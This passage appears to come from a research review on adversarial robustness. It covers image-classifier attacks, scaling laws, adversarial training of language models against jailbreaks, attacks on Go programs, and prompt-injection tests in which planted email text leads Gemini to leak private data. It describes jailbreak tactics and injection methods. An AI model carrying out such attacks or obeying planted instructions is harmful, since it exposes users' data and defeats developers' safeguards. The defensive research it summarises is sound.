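All four scores come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. AutoAttack runs a new search against each finished network but always uses the same methods, so it is stronger than a static test and weaker than an attack written for one defence. RobustBench, the public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, excludes defences that depend on randomness during classification. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) explains that adaptive attacks frequently break such defences and that testing them properly takes more care and money.

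The number of ordinary training images grew greatly between 2018 and 2024. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. When a network trains repeatedly on the same images, its robust accuracy on new images eventually starts to fall while its training loss keeps improving, even though the attacks are new each time. Huang and colleagues call synthetic images from an image generator arguably the most effective remedy so far. Training therefore needs varied images as well as new attacks.

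Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks to see what drives robust accuracy. They varied the size of the network, the number of attack steps, the loss formula and the length of training, and gave some networks a million synthetic images. The use of synthetic images, the loss formula and the network's size predicted the result best. The number of attack steps, which ranged from one to ten, mattered less. They then fitted a curve to the best result at each level of computing power C, measured in arithmetic operations:

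$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx 50.86 \times C^{\,0.01}$$

With an exponent of 0.01, doubling the computing power multiplies accuracy by 2^0.01, or about 1.007. A network with 60% accuracy would rise to 60.4%, and a hundred times the computing power would bring it to about 63%.

The best of the 320 networks reached 60.14%. Extrapolating the formula, reaching 73.71% would take about 700 million times as much computing power. Bartoldson and colleagues reached it a year later with perhaps a few dozen times as much, judging by their own formula for training compute. Debenedetti and colleagues had used at most a million synthetic images, and their results also fell short of published ones for reasons they could not find. For example, one recipe that should have given 63.58% gave them 59.92%. Their curve described how more computing power improved results with their recipe and amount of data,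 and it predicted poorly once both changed.

Bartoldson and colleagues treated the amount of data as a variable in its own right. From more than 200 training runs they fitted a law with this form, for synthetic images of perfect quality:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are estimated constants. A bigger network reduces the first term and more images reduce the second. E stays fixed, so the loss levels off no matter how large the network and training set become.

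According to the law, the previous record holder was too large for the compute used to train it, and a network less than a third of its size then beat it by about one point with the same compute. For the 73.71% record, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network on 500 million examples and computed a new attack for each one. The examples came from 300 million different synthetic pictures and a smaller share of real ones.

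Even so, the gain over the previous record was under three points. The law predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, about what people score on the attacked images. Reaching that level would take roughly 10^30 operations, even with unlimited data. This would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years, and is hundreds of millions of times the computation used to set the record. Extrapolating that far is risky, as the earlier curve showed, and a better training method would change the law's constants. But the law is strong evidence that scaling up current methods alone will not close the gap.

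### Attacked images that no longer fit their label

A ceiling of 90% is odd because changes of 8/255 are supposed to be too small to affect how a person classifies an image. Bartoldson and colleagues had three people and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that their best network got wrong under attack. The people did about 25% worse on the attacked images than on the originals, so the attacks themselves had caused much of the difficulty. If people would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average score on the full set is 90.46%.

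Some of the altered images had come to resemble a different class, and others no longer showed anything recognisable. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose its original label, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. The often-quoted figure of a tenth is the human error rate, which also includes mistakes on valid images.

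| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.8 points | 17.0 points |

A little over a quarter of the network's failures came from a flaw in the test, which still counted the original label as correct when it no longer fitted the image. This flaw explains much of the gap between the predicted ceiling and 100%. It does not explain why the network does worse than people, because removing the invalid images raises both scores by about six points and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

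The human study was small, and all three participants belonged to the research team. It also gives little evidence of how well people would resist attacks aimed at them, since the attacks had targeted the network. The share of invalid images may also depend on which network the attacker targets. Earlier research found that attacks on robust networks mislead people more often than attacks on ordinary ones, perhaps because fooling a robust network requires changing what the picture shows.

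### The record in 2026

No later network appears to have raised the record much. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the 98 networks on the same leaderboard in July 2026, and the most robust was still Amini and colleagues' at 75.28%. They had added a filter before each activation function of the network with 73.71%, without changing its parameters. The filter replaces any internal signal close to its average value with that average, which removes small variations that an attacker can exploit. The last 1.6 percentage points of the record therefore came without further training on attacks.

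The filter also makes the gradient zero for signals near the average, which is a reason for caution after the failures of 2018. AutoAttack reduces this concern because it includes a search that uses no gradients, but an attack designed around the filter is a better test than any standard set of attacks.

The choice of test can still greatly affect how robust a defence appears. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, June 2026) describes a defence that adds random noise to each image and then smooths it before classification. Together with adversarial training, this defence reached 74.32% accuracy under AutoAttack and 73.00% under a version that averages over the noise. For a small network with the same kind of preprocessing but no adversarial training, accuracy was 36.5% under a standard attack and about half that, 18.9%, under an attack that took the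 defence into account by averaging over the noise.

Robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, where mistakes are the closest equivalent to false blocks. The record network labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, while the best ordinary networks reach 99.5%, so it makes about thirteen times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking. Bunzel found that the 98 networks were on average 12 points less accurate than the best ordinary network, and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. More than half of the comparisons by design used a similar network because no exact match was available, but the exact matches alone give nearly the same figure, 7.9 points.

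### Changes that the training left out

All these scores assume that the attacker keeps to the limit used in training. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values, and the 8/255 limit lets an attacker change every one of them slightly. Another common threat model limits the overall size of the change, so that

$$\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2+\dots+\delta_{3072}^2}\;\le\;0.5$$

where each δ is the change to one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who spreads this budget evenly changes each value by about 2.3/255, well inside the limit used in training. An attacker who spends it all on four values can change each of them by 64/255, eight times that limit. A network trained only on faint changes spread across the picture has never met anything like this.

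A third kind of limit caps the plain sum of the changes. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing tool, allows sums of up to 10, which is enough to move ten colour values from minimum to maximum. None of the three sets of allowed changes contains the others, so protection against one does not imply protection against another.

Experiments support this, though they differ in how large the loss is. Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018 that training only on attacks with a per-pixel limit gives limited robustness when change is measured in other ways. Stalder and colleagues tested a small network trained with fast adversarial training. The network did well against most attacks but was only 20.9% accurate against one that looks for the smallest overall change. That attack also had a larger budget than the others, so some of the drop is due to its strength rather than its type. Stalder and colleagues also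 cite a 2019 study by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh as evidence that adversarial training can make a network more vulnerable to changes it has not trained on. The developer then has to retrain whenever a new type of attack appears.

The obvious remedy is to train on several types together. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the sets of changes that the three limits allow, the training program searches each set and uses the worst result:

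$$\max_{i\in\{1,2,3\}}\;\max_{\delta\in S_i}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

This is the image-classifier equivalent of adding new attack families to a collection. It takes more computing power because there are three sets to search, and the network may become less accurate on unaltered images because it is trained to meet more requirements at once. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) reports results for two networks of the same design. The one that Maini, Wong and Kolter trained on all three types in 2020 labelled 8,174 of 10,000 unaltered images correctly, while one trained only against attacks with a limit on the sum of the changes labelled 8,706 correctly. The difference of about five percentage points is only weak evidence of such a loss, because the two networks came from different training recipes three years apart.

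Adding types also doesn't show whether a classifier will resist a type nobody thought of. A picture can be rotated, tinted, blurred or partly covered by a sticker. Even a small rotation can change thousands of colour values by large amounts without making the object harder for a person to recognise. None of the three limits describes such changes well.

Tests can also overstate a network's protection against changes it was not trained on. In Stalder and colleagues' tests, the noise and smoothing seemed to help most against such changes, both those limited by overall size and those that altered pixels by more than 8/255. When they wrote an attack for their preprocessing, the unusually large advantage at larger pixel changes disappeared, and they suspect that gradient masking had caused it. A smaller advantage remained, so some of the protection was real.

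Certified defences come with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter a particular answer, including changes made by attacks that nobody has invented yet. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that provide such a proof with little extra computation, by limiting how fast the network's scores can change as the image changes. If the top score leads the runner-up by a wide margin, a small change cannot close the gap. But the proof holds only for the chosen measure of size, and it does not show that the answer is correct. Huang and colleagues add that certified networks often do worse than adversarially trained ones under actual attacks.

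### From pixels to text

Language model developers can overestimate their defences in almost the same ways that image researchers did. A developer who trains on stored jailbreaks and then tests on similar ones repeats the static tests of 2018. Testing with last year's best adaptive attack is only modestly better, as the thirteen defences showed. The attack used in training also has to be good at finding the current model's errors, or the model may learn to resist little beyond that attack.

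The scaling results carry over much less well to text, because they depend on a defined set of allowed changes. With the 8/255 limit, a program can search the set, check that it has stayed inside, and assume that the correct label is nearly always unchanged. Text has no such set and no agreed measure of distance. The kind of proof that Brau and colleagues describe requires such a measure, and a distance between word sequences would help only if it reflected what the user is asking for, since replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

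In this respect, a language model under attack is more like an image classifier facing rotations and stickers than one facing changes within the 8/255 limit. Jailbreaks that rely on role play and jailbreaks that rely on translation are different types of change. The steady rise from 44% to 75% took place within a single type, so it is weak evidence that collecting more jailbreaks would bring similar progress against new families. The slow pace of that rise does not prove that collecting more would fail, since the image task is harder than the language task in some ways.

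An image classifier in these tests has to choose one of ten labels for every picture, however strange, whereas a language model can refuse a suspicious request, though it will also refuse some harmless ones. The attacker in the image experiments also has the complete network and can calculate which change to a picture is most likely to cause an error, while most attackers of a commercial language model see only its replies. Bartoldson and colleagues worried that if researchers cannot secure a classifier for tiny pictures, securing large general models may be impractical or even impossible. That worry applies most to models whose parameters anyone can download, because their attackers have the same full access as the attackers in the image experiments.

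## Experiments that vary how much attack data a language model sees

Several research groups have trained language models on different amounts or kinds of attack data and then measured how many new attacks worked. In one study, 15 harmful examples were enough to stop nearly every test attack, while in another a similar result took tens of thousands. Much of the disagreement among the studies comes from what the models could do before this training and how new the test attacks really were.

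### Fresh attacks in every round

The experiment most like the work on image classifiers is in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI. The researchers applied adversarial training to language models with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. They turned the models into classifiers that choose between two labels for a text, for example to decide whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive, or which of two chatbot conversations is less harmful. An attack succeeded if it changed a correct answer into a wrong one, so nobody had to judge whether a response was harmful.

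Each attack added a short string of odd-looking text to the prompt. The strongest search used the model's parameters to find a string that would change the answer. A weaker search did not need the parameters, and the simplest method tried random strings.

Before training against attacks, larger models were only sometimes harder to attack. On film reviews, the strongest search succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

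In each round of adversarial training, the program attacked the current model, added 200 new attacks to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples, of which up to 800 came from the pool and the rest were ordinary texts. When the pool grew too large to use in full, the program favoured recent attacks and those that still caused a high loss. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved. The protection also held against a search with twice as many steps as the longest one used in training.

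Five rounds produced only 1,000 attacks, so a fairly small number of examples had a large effect. But we can't infer from this experiment what a larger fixed collection would do, because the attacks were always new. The search also grew from 8 steps to 64 during training, because short searches had almost stopped finding attacks that worked. The number of attacks, their strength and the amount of training all increased together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

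### What each side has to spend

Even after adversarial training, attackers who used more computing power succeeded more often. Howe and colleagues describe the relationship with a formula that can be written as

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = c\,\kappa^{a}$$

where ρ is the attack success rate, κ is the computing power spent on the attack, and c and a are constants fitted to each model. The left side is the odds of success. If a were 0.5, for example, raising the success rate from 1% to 10% would take about 120 times as much computing power. Training made a given amount of effort less useful to the attacker. On the spam task, an amount that had broken half the examples broke fewer than a tenth after a little adversarial training. But further effort still brought further success.

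To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues estimated how much the attacker must spend to keep the success rate at 2% as the defender spends more. On a graph with logarithmic scales the results lie roughly along a line, which corresponds to

$$A = k\,D^{s}$$

Here D is the computing power the defender uses for adversarial training, A is the amount the attacker uses on each input, k is a constant, and s is the slope of the line. If the slope were 1, the attacker would have to double A whenever the defender doubled D. The slope was below 1 for every model size in the study. The paper gives no single value, but if the slope were 0.5, an attacker could keep pace with a fourfold increase in D by doubling A, because 4^0.5 is 2. A hundredfold increase in D would require only a tenfold increase in A.

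A slope below 1 means that each doubling of the defender's budget less than doubles what the attacker must spend, which is a form of diminishing returns. The slope does not show which side spends more in total. The defender spends on training once, while the attacker spends again on each input, and at a 2% success rate only one input in fifty succeeds. Research from 2024 on attacks that fill a very long prompt with examples found a related pattern. Training raised the effort an attacker initially needed but did not change how success grew with further effort.

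Howe and colleagues also argue that increasing model size may eventually favor the defender. On their graph, the lines for larger models lie closer to the region where attacking takes more computing power than defending. If that trend continues, a large enough model would take more computing power to attack than to train. Larger models also needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of protection, but each round took so much more computing power that the total was higher.

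This argument extrapolates from models of up to about 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It also assumes that attackers keep using a similar search. When the researchers tested models on a different attack from the one used in training, the slope was even worse for the defender. More capable models are also more attractive targets, as Howe and colleagues point out, so attackers may be willing to spend more on them. On the other hand, existing methods that find training attacks with less computing power could improve the defender's slope.

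Because the models were classifiers, the findings apply more directly to safety classifiers than to chat models. Howe and colleagues also attacked some chat models and found that the larger ones resisted better, but they did not run the rounds of adversarial training on them.

### The same attack in a different place

A developer cannot know which attacks people will use, so Howe and colleagues also tested models on attacks that differed from those in training.

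| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest search, string at the end | Weaker search, string at the end | Protection carried over at every model size |
| Random strings at the end | Strongest search, string at the end | Success against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%; larger models gained less |
| Strongest search, string at the end | Same search, string 90% of the way through the text | Larger models kept most of their protection; small ones gained slowly or stopped improving |
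| Strongest search, string at the end | Same search, string at the front | No model was reliably protected |

The second row supports a lesson from the image experiments that training on weak attacks protects poorly against strong ones. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models learned a crude rule, such as distrusting any strange ending, which larger models had already learned not to rely on.

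The last row is more worrying for someone who stores attacks. Training these models on nonsense strings at one end of a prompt gave little protection against strings at the other end, even though the same search produces both and most people would put them in the same attack family. A developer who had sorted attacks by search method would have counted the whole family as covered. The researchers tested strings at the front only once for each model because that test takes much more computing power, but other tasks gave similar results.

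Larger models did better when the string moved only a short way, and Howe and colleagues suggest that protection against less familiar attacks may also improve with size. In their largest models, however, protection did not yet extend to strings at the front of the prompt.

### One example and a thousand imitations

When somebody reports a new jailbreak, the developer may have only one example of it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much protection a developer can get from that example. The researchers used six jailbreak strategies, including hiding a request in a code and leading a conversation gradually towards a forbidden topic. For each strategy, they gave a language model one successful attack and had it write up to 1,000 imitations that made other harmful requests. They then trained a safety classifier on these imitations and on harmless messages from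 real users.

The retrained classifier cut the success rate of new attacks using the same six strategies to about 0.4% of its original level. For altered versions of the strategies, it cut the rate to about 6.4% of its original level. The researchers adjusted the classifier's threshold to avoid a rise in false blocks, and refusals of harmless messages rose only slightly.

The altered versions closely resembled the attacks in training, although *Rapid Response* calls them "out-of-distribution". For example, one used a different code, and another hid the request in a different kind of document. The training data included an example of every strategy in the test. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a few examples can cover much of a known family, but it gives no evidence about protection against a new family. Peng and colleagues could have tested that by training on five strategies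 and testing on the sixth.

The study also tested how much the number of examples matters. With no imitations, the classifier trained on one example of each strategy, repeated many times, and 12% of attacks succeeded, averaged over the familiar and altered versions. Adding 1,000 imitations per strategy reduced this to about 1.3%. The researchers kept the training set the same size by repeating examples where necessary, so the improvement came from having more distinct examples rather than from longer training.

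A larger collection of attacks is of limited use to a defence that can only memorise surface features. Like the trained classifier, a filter that looked for patterns of text was very effective against the familiar strategies after one example of each, but it did much worse than the classifier on the altered versions. The imitations also helped the filter less, roughly halving the attack success rate against it.

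This approach starts only after someone notices a successful attack. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it may be inadequate where a single harmful answer can do great damage. It is better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges, because the developer then has time to respond.

### Thousands of tactics from user logs

Real users invent far more than six strategies. *WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) searched two large public logs of chatbot conversations, whose users had not been instructed to break the chatbot, for prompts that had drawn harmful answers from a lightly trained model. The researchers read about 200 of these prompts and listed 35 tactics, then had GPT-4 look for those tactics and any new ones in the rest. It found 105,438 uses of a tactic in 16,854 prompts, about six per prompt. A program grouped similar descriptions of tactics into 5,688 clusters.

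The two logs overlapped little. One contained 2,526 clusters, the other 3,903, and the two combined 5,688. If the program counted clusters the same way each time, only about 740 appeared in both logs, so more than two thirds of the clusters in the smaller log were missing from the larger one. We would expect this from a long tail of rare tactics, and a third log would probably have added many more clusters. However, some of the apparent variety may come from the sorting, because GPT-4 can describe one tactic in several ways that end up in different clusters.

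Jiang and colleagues combined two to seven of these tactics to turn plain harmful requests into jailbreaks. They also wrote harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, to teach models when not to refuse. They then trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures, always alongside general training data with the refusals removed. The table gives the results on their own jailbreak test and on DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a separate collection of human-written jailbreaks, with false blocks on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks in the last column.

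| Safety data in training | Success, own test | Success, DAN | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain requests, harmful and harmless | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| All four types | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Both harmful types, no harmless ones | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |

Training on plain harmful requests gave limited protection against jailbreaks, and the model needed examples of jailbreaks to do much better. When trained on jailbreaks alone, however, it answered 20.8% of plain harmful requests, compared with 3.1% when trained on all four types. Without harmless examples (the bottom row), the model stopped nearly every attack in the researchers' own test, but it also refused over half of the harmless lookalikes. It did worse on the DAN prompts than the model trained on all four types, so harmless examples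 seem to have helped the model trained on them learn what makes a prompt harmful.

Before safety training, the attacks in the first two columns of results worked about equally often. Training on all four types cut success about 42-fold on the researchers' own test but less than fivefold on DAN. The same program produced the training attacks and the researchers' own test attacks. The DAN prompts came from elsewhere, although the user logs probably contained similar ones. The researchers' own test therefore probably overstates the protection against other attacks.

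Jiang and colleagues also varied the amount of safety data. They scored each model by averaging the share of harmful requests it resisted and the share of harmless requests it answered. Adding 2,000 safety examples produced a large improvement, but reaching a score above 95% took up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general examples. The larger safety sets contained more plain requests as well as more jailbreaks, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of collecting jailbreaks.

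### More examples or more kinds of attack

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) later varied the two separately in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*. They collected 2,949 dangerous requests and rewrote them in many attack styles, keeping the styles and topics used for testing out of the training data. They then trained four chat models on pairs of responses to the same attack, one safe and one unsafe, to make the safe response more likely. Each model trained on only the 2,153 to 6,410 attacks that had worked against it.

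Training on the whole set lowered the success rate of attacks in unseen styles by 10 to 30 percentage points. Three of the four models got most of this reduction from the first 2,000 examples, while the smallest kept improving at about the same pace. The researchers also trained models on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 12 attack styles. More styles sometimes helped, but not significantly, and the number of examples had a stronger effect. They note that this contradicts earlier work, which found variety more important.

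Whether a test attack counts as "unseen" again depends on how one groups the attacks. One of the nine test styles came from a method that had also supplied two of the training styles, and the other eight came from methods absent from training. All the test attacks were fixed templates, so the result shows that protection can spread from some templates to others, but not how well the models would resist someone who wrote new attacks after seeing the models refuse.

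Training on more data also made some models refuse more harmless requests. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues added examples from other sources and tested the models on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. After 50,000 training examples, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters refused up to 35% of these prompts and up to 70% of a harder subset. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters stayed stable even after 100,000 examples. The amount of attack data that starts to do harm therefore varies by model, and developers can find it only by measuring false blocks as they add data.

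*GuardNet* (2026), which describes a detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections, assumes that the range of attack types matters more than the volume of data. The detector's training set contains at most 8,000 examples from any one source and a minimum number from each important attack type. The cap is a reasonable precaution against one large source dominating the data, but a design assumption is weaker evidence than an experiment that varies the number of attack types.

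### Fifteen harmful examples

A more recent experiment makes the case for variety look even weaker. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that leaves a chat model's parameters unchanged and adjusts the strength of some of its attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of a text. A small added program learns which fifth of the heads to adjust, and by how much for each prompt. The researchers tested the defence on five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, using 2,115 harmful prompts from nine attack types.

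In one set of runs the defence learned from only 15 harmful examples and 15 harmless ones. The researchers varied where the harmful examples came from:

| Source of the 15 harmful examples | Attacks rejected |
|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 96.44% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 98.32% |
| Strings found by automated search | 97.18% |
| Five of each | 96.58% |

A defence trained only on plain requests, with no jailbreaks, rejected nearly all the jailbreaks in the test. It matched training on all three types, and training on either kind of jailbreak alone did slightly better than the mixture, but the differences are too small to rank the sources. Repeating the training on the mixture with three random seeds gave an average of 96.74%, so a gap of 0.14 points could easily be chance.

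The number of examples had a clearer effect. With 15 harmful examples of mixed types, 3.42% of attacks succeeded, compared with 1.31% with 30 examples and 0.95% with 60. The first doubling cut the success rate by more than half and the second by about a quarter. Going from 15 to 60 examples also raised the refusal rate for harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts from 10.1% to 13.0%.

These results seem to contradict those of Jiang and colleagues, whose model still answered 57.5% of jailbreaks after training on plain requests, but the models had very different starting points. The five chat models had already learned to refuse and rejected about 71% of the attacks before the new defence was added. The defence trained each model on the kind of refusals it already gave, so it only had to make existing behaviour more frequent. Jiang and colleagues began with a model that had no safety training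 and removed refusals from its general training data, so their plain examples had to teach it to refuse from scratch. Each of their test attacks also combined several tactics, which may have hidden the harmful request more thoroughly.

If this explanation is right, the value of another stored attack depends on how well the model already recognises the harmful request behind a disguise. The strings that Howe and colleagues moved to different positions in a spam email hid no harmful request, which may be why protection spread less far in that experiment. Different jailbreaks may also work through a shared mechanism inside the model, but we can't tell from success rates alone.

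### When the attacker searches again

*AttentionSwitch* appears to compare training sources using static tests. Obidov and colleagues report adaptive attacks in a separate experiment, where the two attack methods they used succeeded against the undefended models at the same rates as in the main test. This suggests that the main test reused attacks made against the undefended models.

The separate experiment lets us compare static and adaptive tests of the same defence, the version trained on plain requests. One attack method uses the model's parameters to search for a string, and the other has a second language model revise the prompt after seeing each response. Averaged over the five models, their success rates were:

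| Attack method | No defence | Defence, static test | Defence, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a string | 30.5% | 4.4% | 11.1% |
| Revision by a second model | 51.1% | 6.2% | 18.5% |

The defence still helped when the attacker could search against it, and it did better on average than the two rival defences in the same experiment. But the attack success rate averaged 14.8% across the two methods, nearly three times the 5.3% in the static test. Some individual results were much weaker than the average. For the Llama model, most of the protection seen in the static test disappeared when the second model had access to the defended model's responses. Revised prompts then succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 1.7% in the static test and 28.5% with no defence.

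Obidov and colleagues ran these adaptive attacks only against the version trained on plain requests, so it is unclear whether training on examples of three attack types would have protected the models better against an attacker who searches again. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues, also used fixed sets of test prompts to compare amounts and types of data. Howe and colleagues searched for new attacks after training, but they did not vary the number of training attacks separately from their strength. Repeated rounds of attack and defence in the board game Go show more directly what an attacker can still find after the defender has trained.

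## Experiments in which the attacker searches again after training

The most direct way to test training on known attacks is to freeze the trained model and let an attacker search for new attacks against it. Unlike a static test, this measures how often new attacks succeed and how much effort they take.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment at length with programs that play the board game Go. A game ends in a win or a loss, so nobody has to judge whether an attack worked, and the attacker can make only legal moves. A Go program can also learn to resist a trick without getting worse at ordinary play, whereas a language model that resists more jailbreaks may refuse more harmless requests.

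### A strong player with one weakness

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits" per move, and Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64.

In 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a smaller program only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The smaller program won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, although it plays badly enough that amateurs can beat it. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's estimate of the ring's safety is wrong. Tseng and colleagues call this the cyclic attack. A person who understands it can escape by capturing the small inner group first.

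The attacker in these experiments can play as many games as it likes against the frozen defender and can query the defender's network, but it cannot see the parameters. One of Tseng and colleagues' measures of robustness is the cost of the cheapest successful attacker. In simplified form,

$$R_w = \min_{T}\; C(T)$$

where T ranges over ways of training an attacker that wins at least a share w of its games, and C(T) is the computing power that T uses. An experiment can give only an upper limit on R, because somebody may later find a cheaper method. For w = 50%, the cost of training the defender itself is always an upper limit, since a copy of the defender wins half its games against the original. A robust program should therefore cost an attacker nearly as much to beat as it cost to train.

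### Training on the known attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's practice games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker then won 0% of its games. Tseng and colleagues resumed that attacker's training against the improved KataGo, and its win rate rose to 92%. The additional training took 8% as much computing power as the defence.

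They don't say how much search the defender used for the 92%, and search makes a large difference. Against the KataGo version of May 2024, a retrained attacker won 75% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits and 56% when it used 65,536. Training the attacker, including all its predecessors, took 9% as much computing power as training the defender. The retraining alone took 293 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics chip running for a day), less than 1% of the defender's 41,511.

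By then KataGo had also trained on positions from two more recent attackers. One had won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version but won 3% against the new one. The other's win rate fell from 91% to 0%. Training had almost completely stopped the attacks it included, but another variation of the cyclic attack still won most of its games.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer had devoted a tiny share of training to the attack, so Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough defence. They trained a 2022 version of KataGo against the cyclic attacker until its win rate levelled off. Then they retrained the attacker against the improved defender, and repeated both steps. About 18% of the defender's training games were against the latest attacker, and the rest were against itself.

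After nine rounds, the defender beat all the earlier attackers, losing only a few percent of games when it had a moderate amount of search. Tseng and colleagues then tested the finished defender by training the latest attacker further against it and by training two other attackers that had never played the intermediate versions.

| Defender | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's compute, as a share of the defender's |
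|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| After nine rounds | Continued from earlier rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Continued from earlier rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | First new attacker | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| After nine rounds | First new attacker | 4,096 | 4% | under 5% |
| After nine rounds | Second new attacker | 512 | 91% | 9% |
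| After nine rounds | Second new attacker | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

When searching with 512 visits, well above the threshold for superhuman play, the defender lost most of its games to new attackers. With less search, the first new attacker learned to beat the defender faster than the original attacker had learned to beat the version of KataGo without adversarial training.

Nine rounds of training made the defender much harder to beat at 4,096 visits. The original attacker had won nearly every game at that level against the 2022 version, but the two new attackers won about one in twenty against the trained defender. Both new attackers had stopped improving by the end of their training.

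This may overstate the gain, because progress in such training is erratic. The original attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked at high search. The attacker whose training continued from earlier rounds had trained against opponents using at most 512 visits, yet it still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. So even at very high search, the defender had a serious weakness that the two new attackers had not found.

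The figure of under 5% overstates the gap between the attacker's compute and the defender's. About three quarters of the defender's 28,296 GPU-days went to ordinary Go training before the nine rounds began. The defensive part, including training all the attackers the defender practised against, took about 6,600 GPU-days. The first new attacker used 1,401 GPU-days, which is still only about 21% of that.

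Most of the compute in the nine rounds went to finding attacks. Training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days used to train the defender against existing attackers. Defending against a fixed attack therefore takes little compute once somebody has found it. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, and they suggest looking for faster ways to produce varied attacks.

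### One family that training did not cover

All three attackers that beat the nine-round defender used the cyclic attack. They varied the size and position of the inner group and the shape of the stones around it. Human players see little difference between these variations, and the same reply defeats them all. The defender had trained against nine versions of the attack but failed to generalise to new versions that a Go player would put in the same family. Similarly, the models in Howe and colleagues' experiment resisted strings at the end of a prompt but did not reliably resist them at the front.

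The experiments are weaker evidence about how many other kinds of attack exist. Most of the attackers began as copies of one that already used the cyclic attack, so it is unsurprising that they found variations of it. Only two began from an early version that had not discovered it. One of these found a cyclic attack anyway, and the other found a new kind of attack.

Tseng and colleagues call this new attack the gift attack. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits, using 6% as much computing power as the defender. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The attack worked much less well when KataGo searched more.

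They also tested whether the cyclic weakness came from KataGo's type of network by training a program with a different design, a vision transformer, with no special defence. An attacker adapted to it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, so changing the design did not remove the weakness. That attacker had used more than four times as much computing power as the defender, mostly before it was adapted. The weakness may arise because such programs learn by playing themselves, and a program that never tries the cyclic attack never has to learn how to answer it.

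### New searches against Gemini

The Gemini tests by Shi and colleagues are a close counterpart for language models. Each attack was a prompt injection in an email or a calendar entry, and it succeeded if Gemini sent private information, such as a passport number, to the attacker. Google DeepMind used automated searches to find injections that worked, then produced thousands of variations. It paired each one with a generated response that carried out the user's request and ignored the planted instructions. It then trained Gemini 2.5 on these pairs and with further reinforcement learning, in which a model tries responses and is rewarded for good ones.

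Shi and colleagues first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 stored prompts containing planted texts that a search had found using Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. They then ran three search methods directly against Gemini 2.5. The table gives the share of test conversations in which the best planted text from each search worked.

| Scenario | Search method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
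|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Branching search in plain language | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Plain-language revision with a critic model | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Search for random-looking strings | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | Branching search in plain language | 100% | 94.6% |
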